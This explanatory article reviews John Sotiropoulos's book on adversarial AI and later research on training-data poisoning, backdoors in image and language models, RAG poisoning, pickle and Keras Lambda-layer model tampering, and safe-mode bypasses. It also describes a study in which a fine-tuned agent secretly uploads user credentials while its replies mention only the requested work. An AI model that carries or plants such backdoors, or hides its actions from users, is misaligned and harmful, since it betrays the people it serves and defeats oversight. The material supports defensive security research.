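# John Sotiropoulos on data poisoning, model tampering and AI supply chain attacks

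## Who John Sotiropoulos is and the system his book attacks

John Sotiropoulos is a security specialist with a background in software engineering. He writes about adversarial AI, attacks that exploit how a machine learning model learns or makes decisions rather than flaws in the software around it. Packt, a technical publisher, released his book, *Adversarial AI Attacks, Mitigations, and Defense Strategies*, on July 26, 2024. Its second part covers attacks on AI systems during development. An attacker may alter the training data (data poisoning), place malicious logic in a finished model (which he calls a Trojan horse), or attack through the packages, ready-made models and datasets that developers take from others (the AI supply chain).

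### Career and current posts

Sotiropoulos has been a developer, chief technology officer, vice president of engineering and chief architect, according to a 2025 speaker biography from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project. His author page at the bookseller Alibris lists him, around the time of the book, as a senior security architect at Kainos, a British IT company, where he worked on national-scale systems for government, regulators and healthcare. He later became the company's head of AI security.

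Many profiles still place Sotiropoulos at Kainos, but they are out of date. An OWASP GenAI Security Project press release listed him there in December 2025. A month later, he introduced himself as a practitioner at DeepCyber.AI in the slides for a talk, *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026). By August 2026, his OWASP GenAI Security Project profile page, *John Sotiropoulos*, listed him as founder of Deep Cyber Ltd. He seems to have moved around the turn of the year.

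Alongside these jobs, Sotiropoulos has worked with OWASP, a community organization best known for its "Top 10" lists of security risks. He was a founding co-lead of the list for applications built on large language models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. He now sits on the board of the GenAI Security Project and co-leads its Agentic Security Initiative, which deals with AI agents, systems in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with software tools. He also wrote the implementation guide for the UK government's code of practice on AI security.

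### The book

Sotiropoulos wrote for people who know security but know little about how a model works. In the book's *Preface*, which the bookseller Schweitzer Online reproduces, he lists security architects, penetration testers, incident responders and developers who build AI systems among his readers. He assumes no expertise in machine learning, but Packt, the publisher, says on its own page that readers need a basic understanding of machine learning concepts. One satisfied customer there also warns that a reader had "better have solid AI design and cybersecurity" in the recent past.

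The book has nineteen chapters in five parts. Part 1 covers the basics of machine learning, the building of a sample service and a first attack on it. Part 2 covers attacks during development, with a chapter each on poisoning, model tampering and the supply chain. Part 3 covers models already in use, and Part 4 covers generative AI, including deepfakes and attacks on language models. Part 5 explains how to organize the defense through threat modeling (working out in advance who might attack a system, and how) and MLSecOps, which builds security checks into each stage of a model's training, approval and deployment.

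In most chapters on attacks, Sotiropoulos plays the attacker, then explains how to stop the attack. He acknowledges that the underlying research, thousands of papers that he tries to group into themes, consists largely of lab experiments. His own demonstrations are also lab experiments, and they show how an attack works but not how often criminals use it.

Help Net Security's reviewer called *Adversarial AI Attacks, Mitigations, and Defense Strategies* a serious reference for people who secure AI systems. The reviewer found the hands-on attacks technical but thought they showed how easily a vulnerability can enter a machine learning pipeline. The reviewer also thought security leaders would find the coverage of defenses most useful, but did not assess whether those defenses work.

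### How a model learns, and what ends up in the file

A machine learning model gets its rules from examples rather than from a programmer. O'Reilly's *Machine Learning*, a textbook chapter, explains that a developer who wants software to tell cats from dogs trains a model on photographs of both instead of coding an algorithm for the task, and that success depends on the learning algorithm and on the quality and volume of the data.

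In supervised learning, the most common form of training, every example has a label that gives the correct answer, such as "cat" or "dog". The model predicts an answer and then adjusts its internal parameters according to its error, as Sotiropoulos puts it in *Types of ML and the ML life cycle*, a section that Packt has put online. In a neural network, most of these parameters are weights. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products, and passes the result through a simple function to the next layer of units. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. For every weight, the training algorithm calculates whether a slight increase or decrease would reduce the error, and moves the weight a little in that direction. It repeats this over many thousands of examples until the predictions are good.

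What the model has learned is then stored in its weights, a very long list of numbers that contains no rule about whiskers for a reviewer to read. Nobody can check the weights for sabotage the way a programmer can check a program line by line, and this causes much of the trouble that follows.

After training, the developer serializes the model by saving its weights and a description of its layers to a file. A server loads the file and runs the model on new inputs, which is called inference. During inference, the weights stay fixed, and the model takes an image and returns a score for each possible class. The file can end up far from the machine that produced it, and in some formats, such as Python's pickle, it can also contain code that runs when someone loads it.

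### ImRecS

For much of the book, Sotiropoulos attacks an image recognition service, which he shortens to ImRecS. Its core is a convolutional neural network, which passes small grids of weights across a picture to pick out local patterns such as edges. The network learns from CIFAR-10, a public dataset of 60,000 images in ten classes, including airplanes, ships, trucks, cats and frogs. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, with three color values per pixel, so the network receives it as 3,072 numbers.

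In Chapter 2 the reader trains and saves this network, then builds an interface that accepts an image and returns the network's prediction. Chapter 3 adds a small web page for uploading pictures. The page and the prediction interface run on a Linux machine, each in its own container, a sealed package that holds a program and everything it needs. Sotiropoulos says he means to demonstrate concepts, not to offer a blueprint for production security.

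ImRecS is therefore a teaching target, small enough for a reader to train, poison and retrain on a personal computer. A successful attack on it shows that the method works, but not how much effort the same attack would take against a commercial system with far more data and several people watching over it.

### What ordinary security protects

Sotiropoulos secures ImRecS before attacking it. According to the chapter headings in Arlington Public Library's catalog, he starts with code and artifacts (the files that development produces). He then scans outside packages for known vulnerabilities, secures the notebooks in which data scientists write and run their code, and protects models from malicious code. Last, he adds these measures to the automated pipelines that build and release the software. The next heading is "Bypassing security with adversarial AI".

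Sotiropoulos writes that these controls are very effective at protecting the environment and artifacts of AI, but that they do not protect "the logic embedded in its brain". Access control determines who may open or replace the model file, encryption makes a stolen copy unreadable, and vulnerability scanning compares the installed packages with a list of known flaws. Each of them treats the model as an object to be guarded, and even a perfectly guarded model can misclassify an airplane as a bird.

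Sotiropoulos imagines a border force using ImRecS to spot airplanes and raise an alert when one tries to intrude. The service is hardened, so criminals cannot break in and tamper with the model, but they have some control over what the camera sees.

A simplified calculation shows why that may be enough. Suppose a model computes its "airplane" score by multiplying each of the 3,072 numbers in an image by a weight and adding up the results. The numbers run from 0 to 1, and the weights have an average size of 0.1. An attacker shifts every number by 0.01, downward where the weight is positive and upward where it is negative. Each change has little effect, but together they lower the score by 0.01 × 0.1 × 3,072, or about 3.1, which could easily take it below the threshold for an alert. A person would still see the same airplane. Real networks are more complicated, but small changes add up in them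 in much the same way.

To know which way to push each number, the attacker needs the weights or a good imitation of the model. At a real border someone would also have to get the pattern onto an airplane, which is harder than editing an image file. Neither difficulty involves access control or encryption, so the example supports Sotiropoulos's claim at the end of Chapter 2 that traditional security "is not enough" to stop adversarial AI. At the start of Chapter 3 he goes further and calls traditional cybersecurity "inadequate" against these attacks. That is fair only if "inadequate" means "insufficient by itself", since he spends a good part of the book's opening setting up a service that he then secures by traditional means.

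### Attacks on development and attacks on deployed models

Disguising the airplane from the camera is an attack on a deployed model. The attacker leaves the weights unchanged and looks for an input that the model handles badly. In Part 3, Sotiropoulos covers these as evasion attacks and calls the crafted changes to the input perturbations.

The smugglers could instead slip their own pictures into the training set. Training would fit the weights to those pictures like any others, and might leave the model with a backdoor, hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern. The finished file would still pass every ordinary test of authenticity. The right people would have produced it on the right machine, and its checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents, which changes if anyone alters the file) would match. Guarding the file after training would not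 remove the backdoor.

It makes sense to treat development separately because the defender has to look in different places, at the data and components that went into the model and at who could touch them. Sotiropoulos gives a different reason at the opening of Chapter 7. He says adversaries "will not always have access to the model development process", and those who lack it must work on the deployed model. The boundary is looser than this suggests, because his introduction to Part 2 includes attackers who never enter the development environment but reach it through packages, pre-trained models, pickle files and public datasets. The attacks in Part 2 all leave the developers with a compromised model or a compromised workplace, whether or not the attacker had login credentials.

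The boundary between Parts 2 and 3 also doesn't match the one in Chapter 3 between files and learned logic. Poisoned data corrupts what the model learns, and conventional tools don't detect this. A model file with hidden code is much closer to ordinary malware, and scanning and access control have a real chance of stopping it. Chapter 3 already has a heading for securing models from malicious code. Part 2 therefore mixes attacks that security teams already have most of the tools to handle with attacks for which they have few.

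OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats* divides the field similarly, treating the engineering environment and the supply chain as separate attack surfaces because data science brings new elements into software development. This is weak corroboration, since Sotiropoulos has been a core member of the Exchange.

### Talks and interviews since the book

His public talks add little to what the book says about poisoning and tampering. In June 2025 he appeared with Hyrum Anderson, director of AI and security at the network company Cisco, on *Knowing the unknowns* (2025), a Kainos podcast episode for business leaders. Sotiropoulos compared adversarial AI to social engineering, or tricking people into mistakes, except that the victim is the AI system. He advised managers to stop asking vendors whether a product is secure, "because the answer will always be yeah", and to ask how the vendor mitigates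 particular risks. He also complained about commentators who publicize endless threats "that may never happen to you". He did not discuss poisoned data or tampered model files.

Anderson said a company can patch a known software flaw, but "it's really hard to patch an open source model". He described one firm that at first blocked all of Hugging Face, the public site where developers share models, and later found controls that let its staff download and try models safely.

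In the episode, Sotiropoulos said that securing AI "isn't any different" from securing earlier applications, and that security teams had coped with the cloud by upgrading what they already did. The tone is far from "inadequate", a word he used when teaching engineers. On the podcast he was reassuring executives, though he did tell them they would need some new techniques. Someone who heard only the podcast would still not guess that a model can pass every conventional check after being deliberately made to give wrong results.

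By 2026 he had turned his attention to agents. His January slides still cover data poisoning and insecure machine learning pipelines, under the heading of predictive AI, but most of the talk concerns agents that attackers hijack or mislead. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), an interview ahead of a security conference in June, he argued that defenders must shift from governance centered on development toward monitoring agents as they run, because attacks now move at machine speed.

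One slide from January is relevant to the book's division between development and deployment. Developers increasingly adapt an agent by giving it a memory to consult in later tasks, instead of retraining the underlying model. Sotiropoulos observes that this moves the risks of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on new data) from controlled training pipelines into systems already in use. An attacker who can write to the memory can change how the agent behaves later without access to the training data or the model file.

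## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

In Chapter 4, Sotiropoulos lists several reasons for poisoning a model's training data. An attacker may want to bias the model on certain inputs, plant a backdoor, or degrade the model until nobody trusts its answers. A competitor may want to embarrass the company that runs it, and a criminal may want a ransom. Embarrassing a company requires damage that people notice, but an attacker who plants a backdoor needs the model to keep working well so that its owner doesn't investigate and retrain it.

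### Mislabeled samples

The simplest attack in the chapter adds wrongly labeled samples to the training set. For example, an attacker could label airplanes as birds in the training data for ImRecS, the book's image recognition service. Sotiropoulos calls this a white-box attack, in which the attacker has access to the data, models and pipelines, either after a break-in or as a malicious insider. But mislabeling requires only the ability to change the labels, which a contractor paid to write them would also have. *Lecture 9 Poisoning Attacks* (Vakanski, 2023) lists outsourcing and data collection among the categories of poisoning attack.

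Sotiropoulos finds that mislabeling has "mixed results" because it does not teach the model what should trigger the mistake. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the book keeps 80% of them for training, which leaves 40,000, about 4,000 of them airplanes. If an attacker relabeled 400 airplanes as birds (an illustrative figure, not one from the book), that would affect 1% of the 40,000 images and 10% of the airplanes.

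Nothing in the pictures distinguishes those 400 airplanes from the other 3,600. Since 90% of the airplanes in the training data are labeled "airplane", that remains the model's best answer. The network may memorize a few of the mislabeled pictures, and its accuracy may drop, but the attacker cannot choose which airplane the model will classify as a bird. The attack is also easy to discover because anyone who looks through the pictures labeled "bird" will find airplanes.

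### The cyan square

A backdoor attack adds a feature that the model can use to predict the false label. In Sotiropoulos's example, the attacker puts a cyan square in the corner of airplane images and labels them as birds. If the attacker does this to the same 400 airplanes, every picture with the square has the label "bird" and every airplane without it has the label "airplane", so the labels no longer conflict. Training can fit both labels by giving the square more weight than the wings and fuselage. The attacker can then make the model classify an airplane as a bird by adding the square.

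Sotiropoulos writes that the model will classify any image with the square as a bird. The training data doesn't guarantee this, because the square appears only in airplane images, and the network might learn to respond only when an airplane and the square appear together. A tester would have to add the square to images of ships and frogs to find out.

The attacker must be able to change both pictures and labels, and later put the square into an input, but does not need to know how the network works. A careful reviewer could still find 400 airplanes among the birds, but the model's test results now show little sign of the attack. The University of Idaho's *Lecture 8 Poisoning Attacks* (2024) describes inserting a trigger into training inputs as the most common form of poisoning.

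### Why an ordinary test misses a backdoor

Researchers judge a backdoor by two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Testers normally leave pictures that already belong to the attacker's chosen class out of the attack success rate, because a model without a backdoor would usually give the same answer for them.

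CIFAR-10 also has 10,000 test images, 1,000 of them airplanes. In an invented example, an unpoisoned model labels 8,000 of the 10,000 images correctly and the poisoned model labels 7,980 correctly. Clean accuracy falls from 80% to 79.8%, a difference that could come from different random starting weights. When a tester adds the cyan square to the 1,000 airplanes, the poisoned model labels 950 of them as birds, an attack success rate of 95%. A test set without the square measures only clean accuracy, so making it ten times larger would not reveal the attack.

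### Hidden triggers and clean labels

Sotiropoulos adapts his hidden-trigger attack from *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, a 2019 paper by Aniruddha Saha, Akshayvarun Subramanya and Hamed Pirsiavash. He builds it with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source library of attacks and defenses. His trigger is an 8-by-8-pixel picture placed five pixels from the image's right and bottom edges. It covers about 6% of the image's 1,024 pixels.

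In the 2019 method, this patch never appears in the training data. Before a network classifies an image, it turns the image into a list of intermediate values, called features. The attacker takes a photograph of a bird and adjusts its pixels slightly until its features resemble those of an airplane with the patch. The picture still looks like a bird to a person, and the label "bird" is correct. Training on such pictures teaches the network to associate these features with the label "bird". When the attacker later presents an airplane with the patch, its features are similar to those of the altered bird pictures, so the network classifies it as a bird.

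A reviewer of the training set would find no patch and no wrong label, but the attacker needs to know the network, or have a close copy, to calculate the features. The method therefore suits attacks on victims who start from a well-known pre-trained model and retrain only its last layers.

The chapter next covers clean-label attacks, in which the altered samples keep their correct labels. The hidden-trigger attack also fits this definition. In the more usual kind, the attacker puts the visible trigger on pictures correctly labeled as birds. But a network can already recognize a bird by its shape, so it is unlikely to learn the square. The attacker therefore first distorts the birds slightly, making their shapes less useful and the square an easier clue.

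Clean-label attacks of this kind are in one way easier to spot than hidden triggers, because the square is visible. Their advantage is that the attacker doesn't need access to the labels, so the attack can work against a company that collects pictures from the public and has its own trusted staff label them.

The last types the chapter covers are global manipulation, gradient-based attacks and algorithm-specific attacks, three advanced types that Sotiropoulos's index places on just two pages. Global manipulation, as the name suggests, targets the model's overall behavior. In a gradient-based attack, the attacker calculates how a small change to a training image would change the trained model, then alters the image in the way that would do the most harm. Calculating this exactly would require retraining the model after every adjustment, so attackers approximate. They need detailed knowledge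 of the training process, but the altered images need not share any pattern that a reviewer could search for. Algorithm-specific attacks exploit how one learning method works. For instance, a support vector machine draws the boundary between two classes using only the samples nearest to it, so a few well-placed samples can shift the boundary.

### Defenses and what they assume

Sotiropoulos begins his defenses with ordinary security. He writes that restricting access to data and encrypting, hashing or signing it make poisoning harder, but these measures need to work together with automated tracking, approvals, monitoring and alerts. Like the checksum on a model file, a hash cannot be used to detect that pictures were already poisoned when they arrived. Data versioning and lineage can help trace them afterward.

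Anomaly detection flags samples that differ from the rest. It relies on poisoned samples looking unusual, so it is better suited to catching a bright square in the corner of an image than a clean-label attack whose pictures look like normal birds. Real photo collections also contain many harmless oddities, each of which may cause a false alarm.

Robustness tests examine the trained model. A tester might add patterns to the test images and count how many of the model's answers change. This works if one of the patterns is close enough to the trigger, but a tester who tries red squares in the top left may miss a trigger that is a cyan square in the bottom right.

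The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) provides the more specialized defenses, and its documentation page *art.defences.detector.poison* describes four. Two of them measure performance. Reject on Negative Impact (RONI) trains a model with and without a suspicious batch and rejects the batch if it lowers accuracy on a validation set. The provenance defense makes a similar comparison for all the data from each source, such as one device. RONI can catch mislabeling that substantially lowers accuracy. But a good backdoor barely affects accuracy on clean data, so it can pass both tests unless the validation set contains the trigger. Baracaldo (2018), describing the research behind these tools, recommends the provenance defense for datasets that include a trusted record of each sample's origin, which many lack.

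ART's other two detectors analyze the network's internal values. Activation clustering records these values for every image with a given label and uses them to sort the images into groups. In the airplane example, 4,400 images are now labeled "bird". The 4,000 real birds should produce different values from the 400 airplanes with squares. Under one available rule, the defense treats the smaller group as poison. The method needs no trusted data, but it assumes that the poisoned images form a separate, smaller group.

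Spectral signatures use the same internal values. For each label, the method finds the direction in which the values vary most, scores every image by its distance along that direction, and removes the highest scorers. The developer must estimate the poisoned share in advance. ART's default is 33%, with a safety multiplier of 1.5. If the filter removes the estimated share times the multiplier from each class, as in the original method, a developer who keeps the defaults discards about half the training set, even if only 1% of it is poisoned.

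Both methods have done well against patches on images, but recent tests have found surprising failures. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that, at 10% poisoning on CIFAR-10, activation clustering caught no poisoned images and spectral signatures scored 0.545, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The paper attributes the first failure to a safeguard in its own implementation, which flags a group only if it is a clear minority. Half the images in the affected class were poisoned, as would happen if 5,000 poisoned images were added to 5,000 real ones, so the poisoned group was not a minority. The paper does not explain the second failure.

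Poisoned audio is even harder to filter. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) tested both filters on a system that recognizes spoken commands, using a noise laid over the speech as the trigger. The filters partly worked when the noise was loud and failed when it was faint. In one case, activation clustering removed about 4% of the poisoned recordings and 24% of the clean ones, and the attack still succeeded 99% of the time.

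Tuning the filter is circular because the best settings depend on the poisoning rate, which is most of what a defender would use the filter to find out. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) found that the usual settings were not the best in more than two-thirds of attacks on models of program code. The best number of directions to examine was more than ten for low poisoning rates and three or fewer for high ones.

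### When someone else hosts the model

In Chapter 15, Sotiropoulos discusses applications built on large language models. Companies that build these applications usually do not train or host the model, so they have no training set of their own to protect. He treats poisoning of the model's original training data as a supply chain risk and focuses on two poisoning routes that exist regardless of who hosts the model.

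One is fine-tuning, which Sotiropoulos describes as the closest most of these developers get to training a model. The earlier attacks apply to fine-tuning fairly directly, with sentences in place of images and a trigger phrase in place of the cyan square.

The other is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds documents relevant to a user's question and passes them to the model with the question. The developer typically makes the documents searchable by converting them into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and storing these in a database, as Packt's *Risks from bringing your own data* explains. An attacker who adds a document that closely matches a likely question can feed the model false information or instructions. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an attack called PoisonedRAG that succeeded more than 90% of the time with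 five malicious documents per question.

This attack leaves the model's weights unchanged, so strictly speaking it is not poisoning of training data, and it is easier to undo. Deleting the document removes the false information from later searches, while a backdoor from fine-tuning stays in the weights even after the developer deletes the data. Packt's text suggests limiting the application to trusted sources, which is easier when the documents are a company's official manuals than when they come from a wiki that every employee can edit.

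### About 250 documents

Before the autumn of 2025, researchers generally assumed that to poison a large model, an attacker had to control a fixed share of its original training data, such as 0.1%. As datasets grew, that share would become an impractical amount of text, so it was reasonable to hope that size would protect the data.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained three models for each combination.

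Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack's success had depended on that share, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest.

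Souly and colleagues also continued the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters so that a trigger would switch its output from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples. The same was true when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, even as they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples. The models behaved normally without the trigger, and mostly did so when given a similar phrase.

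This undermines any defense that looks for a large poisoned share. In the airplane example, poison made up 1% of the data, about 6,000 times the share in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. A spectral filter set for a 33% share is useless at the smaller share, and activation clustering has no "bird" class to sort because ordinary training text has no labels. Even a filter that catches 90% of the poison may leave enough behind, since it would miss 250 of 2,500 planted documents.

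The result is limited because gibberish is easy to teach a model and easy to notice. Souly and colleagues did not show that the backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and in their smaller tests the backdoors did not survive it. More training on clean data also gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

### Replications and limits in 2026

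Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful behavior in *SilentCall*. They fine-tuned an AI agent to upload the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026, while its replies mentioned only the work the user had asked for. Across 161 training runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. As before, whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. But it never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half the data, and success became common only at about 1,000.

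The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs seems to vary with the behavior and the training method, so 250 is not a universal threshold, though the two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. Pallakonda and colleagues also found an upper limit. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the successful backdoors also activated without the trigger, which makes them much easier to detect.

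In October, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor survives later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, they poisoned only the original training data, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents. The backdoor made an agent download and run an attacker's program. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, it survived every later stage of training when poison made up 0.1% of the original data. When the trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, the agent ran the program at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, it did so on only 10.5%. The poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean one.

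That took far more than 250 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 attempts at each. They ran that test only once. They also used the same amount of training data throughout, so the number of poisoned documents and their share of the data rose and fell together, and the experiment doesn't show which of the two matters for a behavior this complicated. Attack success did rise with model size, at least up to 4 billion parameters.

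Hu and colleagues doubt that filtering can solve the problem, because a filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document, and the ones in their study read like ordinary technical prose. They consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that does this. In their test, it caught every malicious action and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones, but the malicious actions were all the same command.

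## Malicious logic inside a model file

Poisoning works only if an attacker can get bad samples into the training data and past the developers' checks. In Chapter 5, Sotiropoulos considers an attacker who can't do this, perhaps because the data is out of reach or because the team has just installed good anomaly detection. This attacker can still reach the finished model and adds malicious logic directly to it. The tampered model behaves much like one with a backdoor learned from poisoned data, but the training data is clean, so inspecting the data won't reveal the tampering.

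### Why loading a pickle file can run code

One way to put malicious code in a model file is to use the pickle format. A pickle file contains a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, which Python follows when it loads the file (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025, *Zero-Trust Artificial Intelligence Model Security Based on Moving Target Defense*). One instruction can import a function installed on the computer, and another can call that function with arguments stored in the file. These instructions normally rebuild the model's parts, but an attacker can use them to import the function that runs operating system commands and pass it a command. The command runs during loading, before the model makes any predictions.

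The attacker's code could steal passwords or change the model itself. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) describes Sleepy Pickle, an attack in which the code alters some of the weights as the model loads, or replaces the functions that handle its input and output. The model can therefore run with altered weights even if the weights stored in the file are genuine.

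Researchers have known since at least 2011 that pickle is unsafe. Sotiropoulos points out that pickle is not recommended for Keras, the library he uses to build ImRecS, yet it "remains a popular choice". The team in his scenario also develops models in PyTorch, a widely used library that uses pickle by default. Pickle is also convenient because it can save many kinds of Python object that stricter formats reject.

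In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026 and found pickle files in 929 (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Gilkarov and Dubin had cited a figure of about 55% for models on the site. The two counts cover different sets of models, so comparing them doesn't measure the decline in pickle use, but most of the popular new repositories contain no pickle files.

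### A layer that checks for a white square

Sotiropoulos saves ImRecS in H5, an older Keras format, to avoid the risks of pickle, but shows that an attacker can still plant a Trojan horse. Keras lets developers insert a short Python function into a network as a Lambda layer, usually for a simple operation such as rescaling values. In his example, the attacker has access to the model and disguises the change as an optimization.

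The attacker first prints a summary of the network's layers to see where a new one would fit, then builds a larger model around the original. The original network still receives the image and calculates ten class scores. The added Lambda layer receives the image and the scores, and checks the nine pixels in the image's top-left corner. If all nine are nearly white, the layer discards the scores and returns a perfect score for "bird". Otherwise it passes the scores on unchanged.

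The attack requires no training and leaves the original weights unchanged. Sotiropoulos writes that the usual data anomaly and robustness tests cannot detect the Trojan horse. Data anomaly tests find nothing because the attacker never touched the data, and a robustness test would need to include a pattern close to the trigger.

His sample code is easier to expose than this suggests. Any photograph with a white top left corner meets the condition, so a service that handles one picture at a time would classify a truck on a white background as a bird. An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss this because of an unintended effect of batching. Keras evaluates images in batches of 32 by default, and the sample code activates the Trojan horse only if every image in the batch has the white corner. A tester who submitted the same images one by one would see the errors.

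Lambda layers also have a drawback for the attacker. Keras saves the function as bytecode, the compiled form that Python runs, and Sotiropoulos warns that this ties it to the environment that produced it. The attacker has to match the Python version, the versions of TensorFlow and other libraries, the machine architecture and the operating system. An insider working on the team's own machines already meets these conditions, but an outsider has to discover them. A later Python upgrade could also stop the tampered model from loading.

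### Custom layers, neural payloads and reprogramming

A custom layer can contain the same logic in a named Python class, which avoids the bytecode problem. The attacker can put the class in a separate file under a misleading name, such as Sotiropoulos's example, "AdvancedDiagnosticsLayer". But the program that loads the model must import and register the class, so the attacker may have to change that program too, which gives reviewers another place to catch the attack. Sotiropoulos doubts that access control and integrity checks would stop an insider who adds the layer during normal development, especially if a company outsources the model to a third party.

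Sotiropoulos concedes that code reviewers can easily spot the simple triggers in both kinds of layer. Neural payload injection replaces the readable rule with a detector, a small second network trained beforehand to recognize the trigger. Sotiropoulos credits the method to *DeepPayload*, a 2021 paper by Yuanchun Li and four colleagues. Arithmetic replaces the usual "if" statement. If the detector outputs a number *d*, close to 1 when the trigger is present and close to 0 otherwise, the combined model could return *d* × (the attacker's answer) + (1 − *d*) × (the original answer). Unlike a rule about nine fixed pixels, a trained detector can also recognize a trigger that appears in different parts of the picture. A reviewer sees more weights instead of a readable rule, although the extra branch is still visible in the architecture.

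*DeepPayload* covered 116 Google Play apps that run a model on the user's device. Sotiropoulos builds an Android app to demonstrate a Trojan horse. Models on phones are easier to reach than models on a company's server because every user receives a copy. An attacker could extract the model, alter it and distribute a modified app. The developer's access controls would not protect the user's copy, but the attacker would still have to persuade people to install the modified app.

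The chapter also covers hijacking, in which an attacker makes someone else's model do a different job. Sotiropoulos describes two ways to do this, code injection and model reprogramming. In the usual form of reprogramming, the attacker calculates a fixed pattern to add to every input and decides what each output will now mean. A network trained on CIFAR-10 might then classify handwritten digits, with "airplane" standing for 0 and "bird" for 2. This doesn't change the model file, so checking the file would reveal nothing wrong.

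### Reviewing code and inspecting the file

Sotiropoulos ends the chapter by admitting that its defenses "rely heavily on the assumption that we can fully control model development". Code review, for example, works well against a Lambda layer that someone adds to the team's source code, but reviewers who read only source code will not see a change made directly to the saved model.

To catch such changes, Sotiropoulos offers a short script that loads an H5 file and raises an alert if it contains a Lambda layer. Loading the file first is a mistake, because a Lambda layer can contain arbitrary Python code that may run while Keras rebuilds the model. A malicious file could attack the machine before the inspection starts. Sotiropoulos himself advises readers in Chapter 3 to scan models before loading them. It would be safer to read the file's description of its layers as text, without building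 the model, or to run the script on an isolated machine that holds no passwords.

The script also doesn't check the layers of a model nested inside another model, because Keras lists the nested model as a single layer. A companion script flags custom layers but counts Lambda layers as standard, so a team would need both scripts.

Sotiropoulos also suggests comparing the model's architecture with an independently generated, approved description. This is a better test, but his sample code takes the approved description from the same file that it later checks. If an attacker altered the file before the first run, the approved description would include the attacker's changes and the model would pass the check.

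Even if the description is trustworthy, the comparison covers only the layers and their settings, so it would miss an attacker who kept the architecture but substituted weights from a poisoned training run. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada tampered with five open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) to make them insert malicious code into particular software projects. He found this "alarmingly simple" and warned that clean-looking output doesn't show whether the weights have been tampered with.

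### Keras safe mode

Since version 2.13, Keras has had a safe mode, on by default, that refuses to load Python code from a Lambda layer in the newer .keras format. It blocks harmless and malicious functions alike. Safe mode originally had no effect on H5 files, the format Sotiropoulos chose for safety.

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, found three ways around safe mode:

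- A model's description could name an ordinary Python function as if it were a layer, including one that runs system commands. Keras 3.9 restricted imports to a list of trusted modules.
- A Lambda layer could call one of Keras's own internal functions to turn safe mode off. Keras tightened its checks again.
- Keras silently ignored the safe mode setting when it loaded an H5 file. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9905* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, rates this flaw as high severity. Keras 3.11.3 fixed it.

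After the second discovery, Google's security team told the researchers that it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary, and that "models are code". Another gap has since appeared in Keras 3.14.0. According to Averlon's *CVE-2026-12481*, when a program rebuilds a layer without specifying whether safe mode is on or off, Keras treats it as off.

Users seem to trust safe mode more than Google does. In a small survey of 53 people who had loaded or shared models, Digregorio and colleagues found that average comfort with loading a shared model rose from 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off to 7.8 with it on. They also found that 2023 versions of Keras were still getting more downloads than most newer releases, so many users may not have the fixes.

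### What model scanners catch

Sotiropoulos recommends checking a file before loading it, using ModelScan, a tool that searches saved models for malicious code. Qin and colleagues compared ModelScan with two other scanners and their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless pickle-based models and 92 malicious ones.

| Scanner | Models it could scan | False alarms | Malicious models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
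| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

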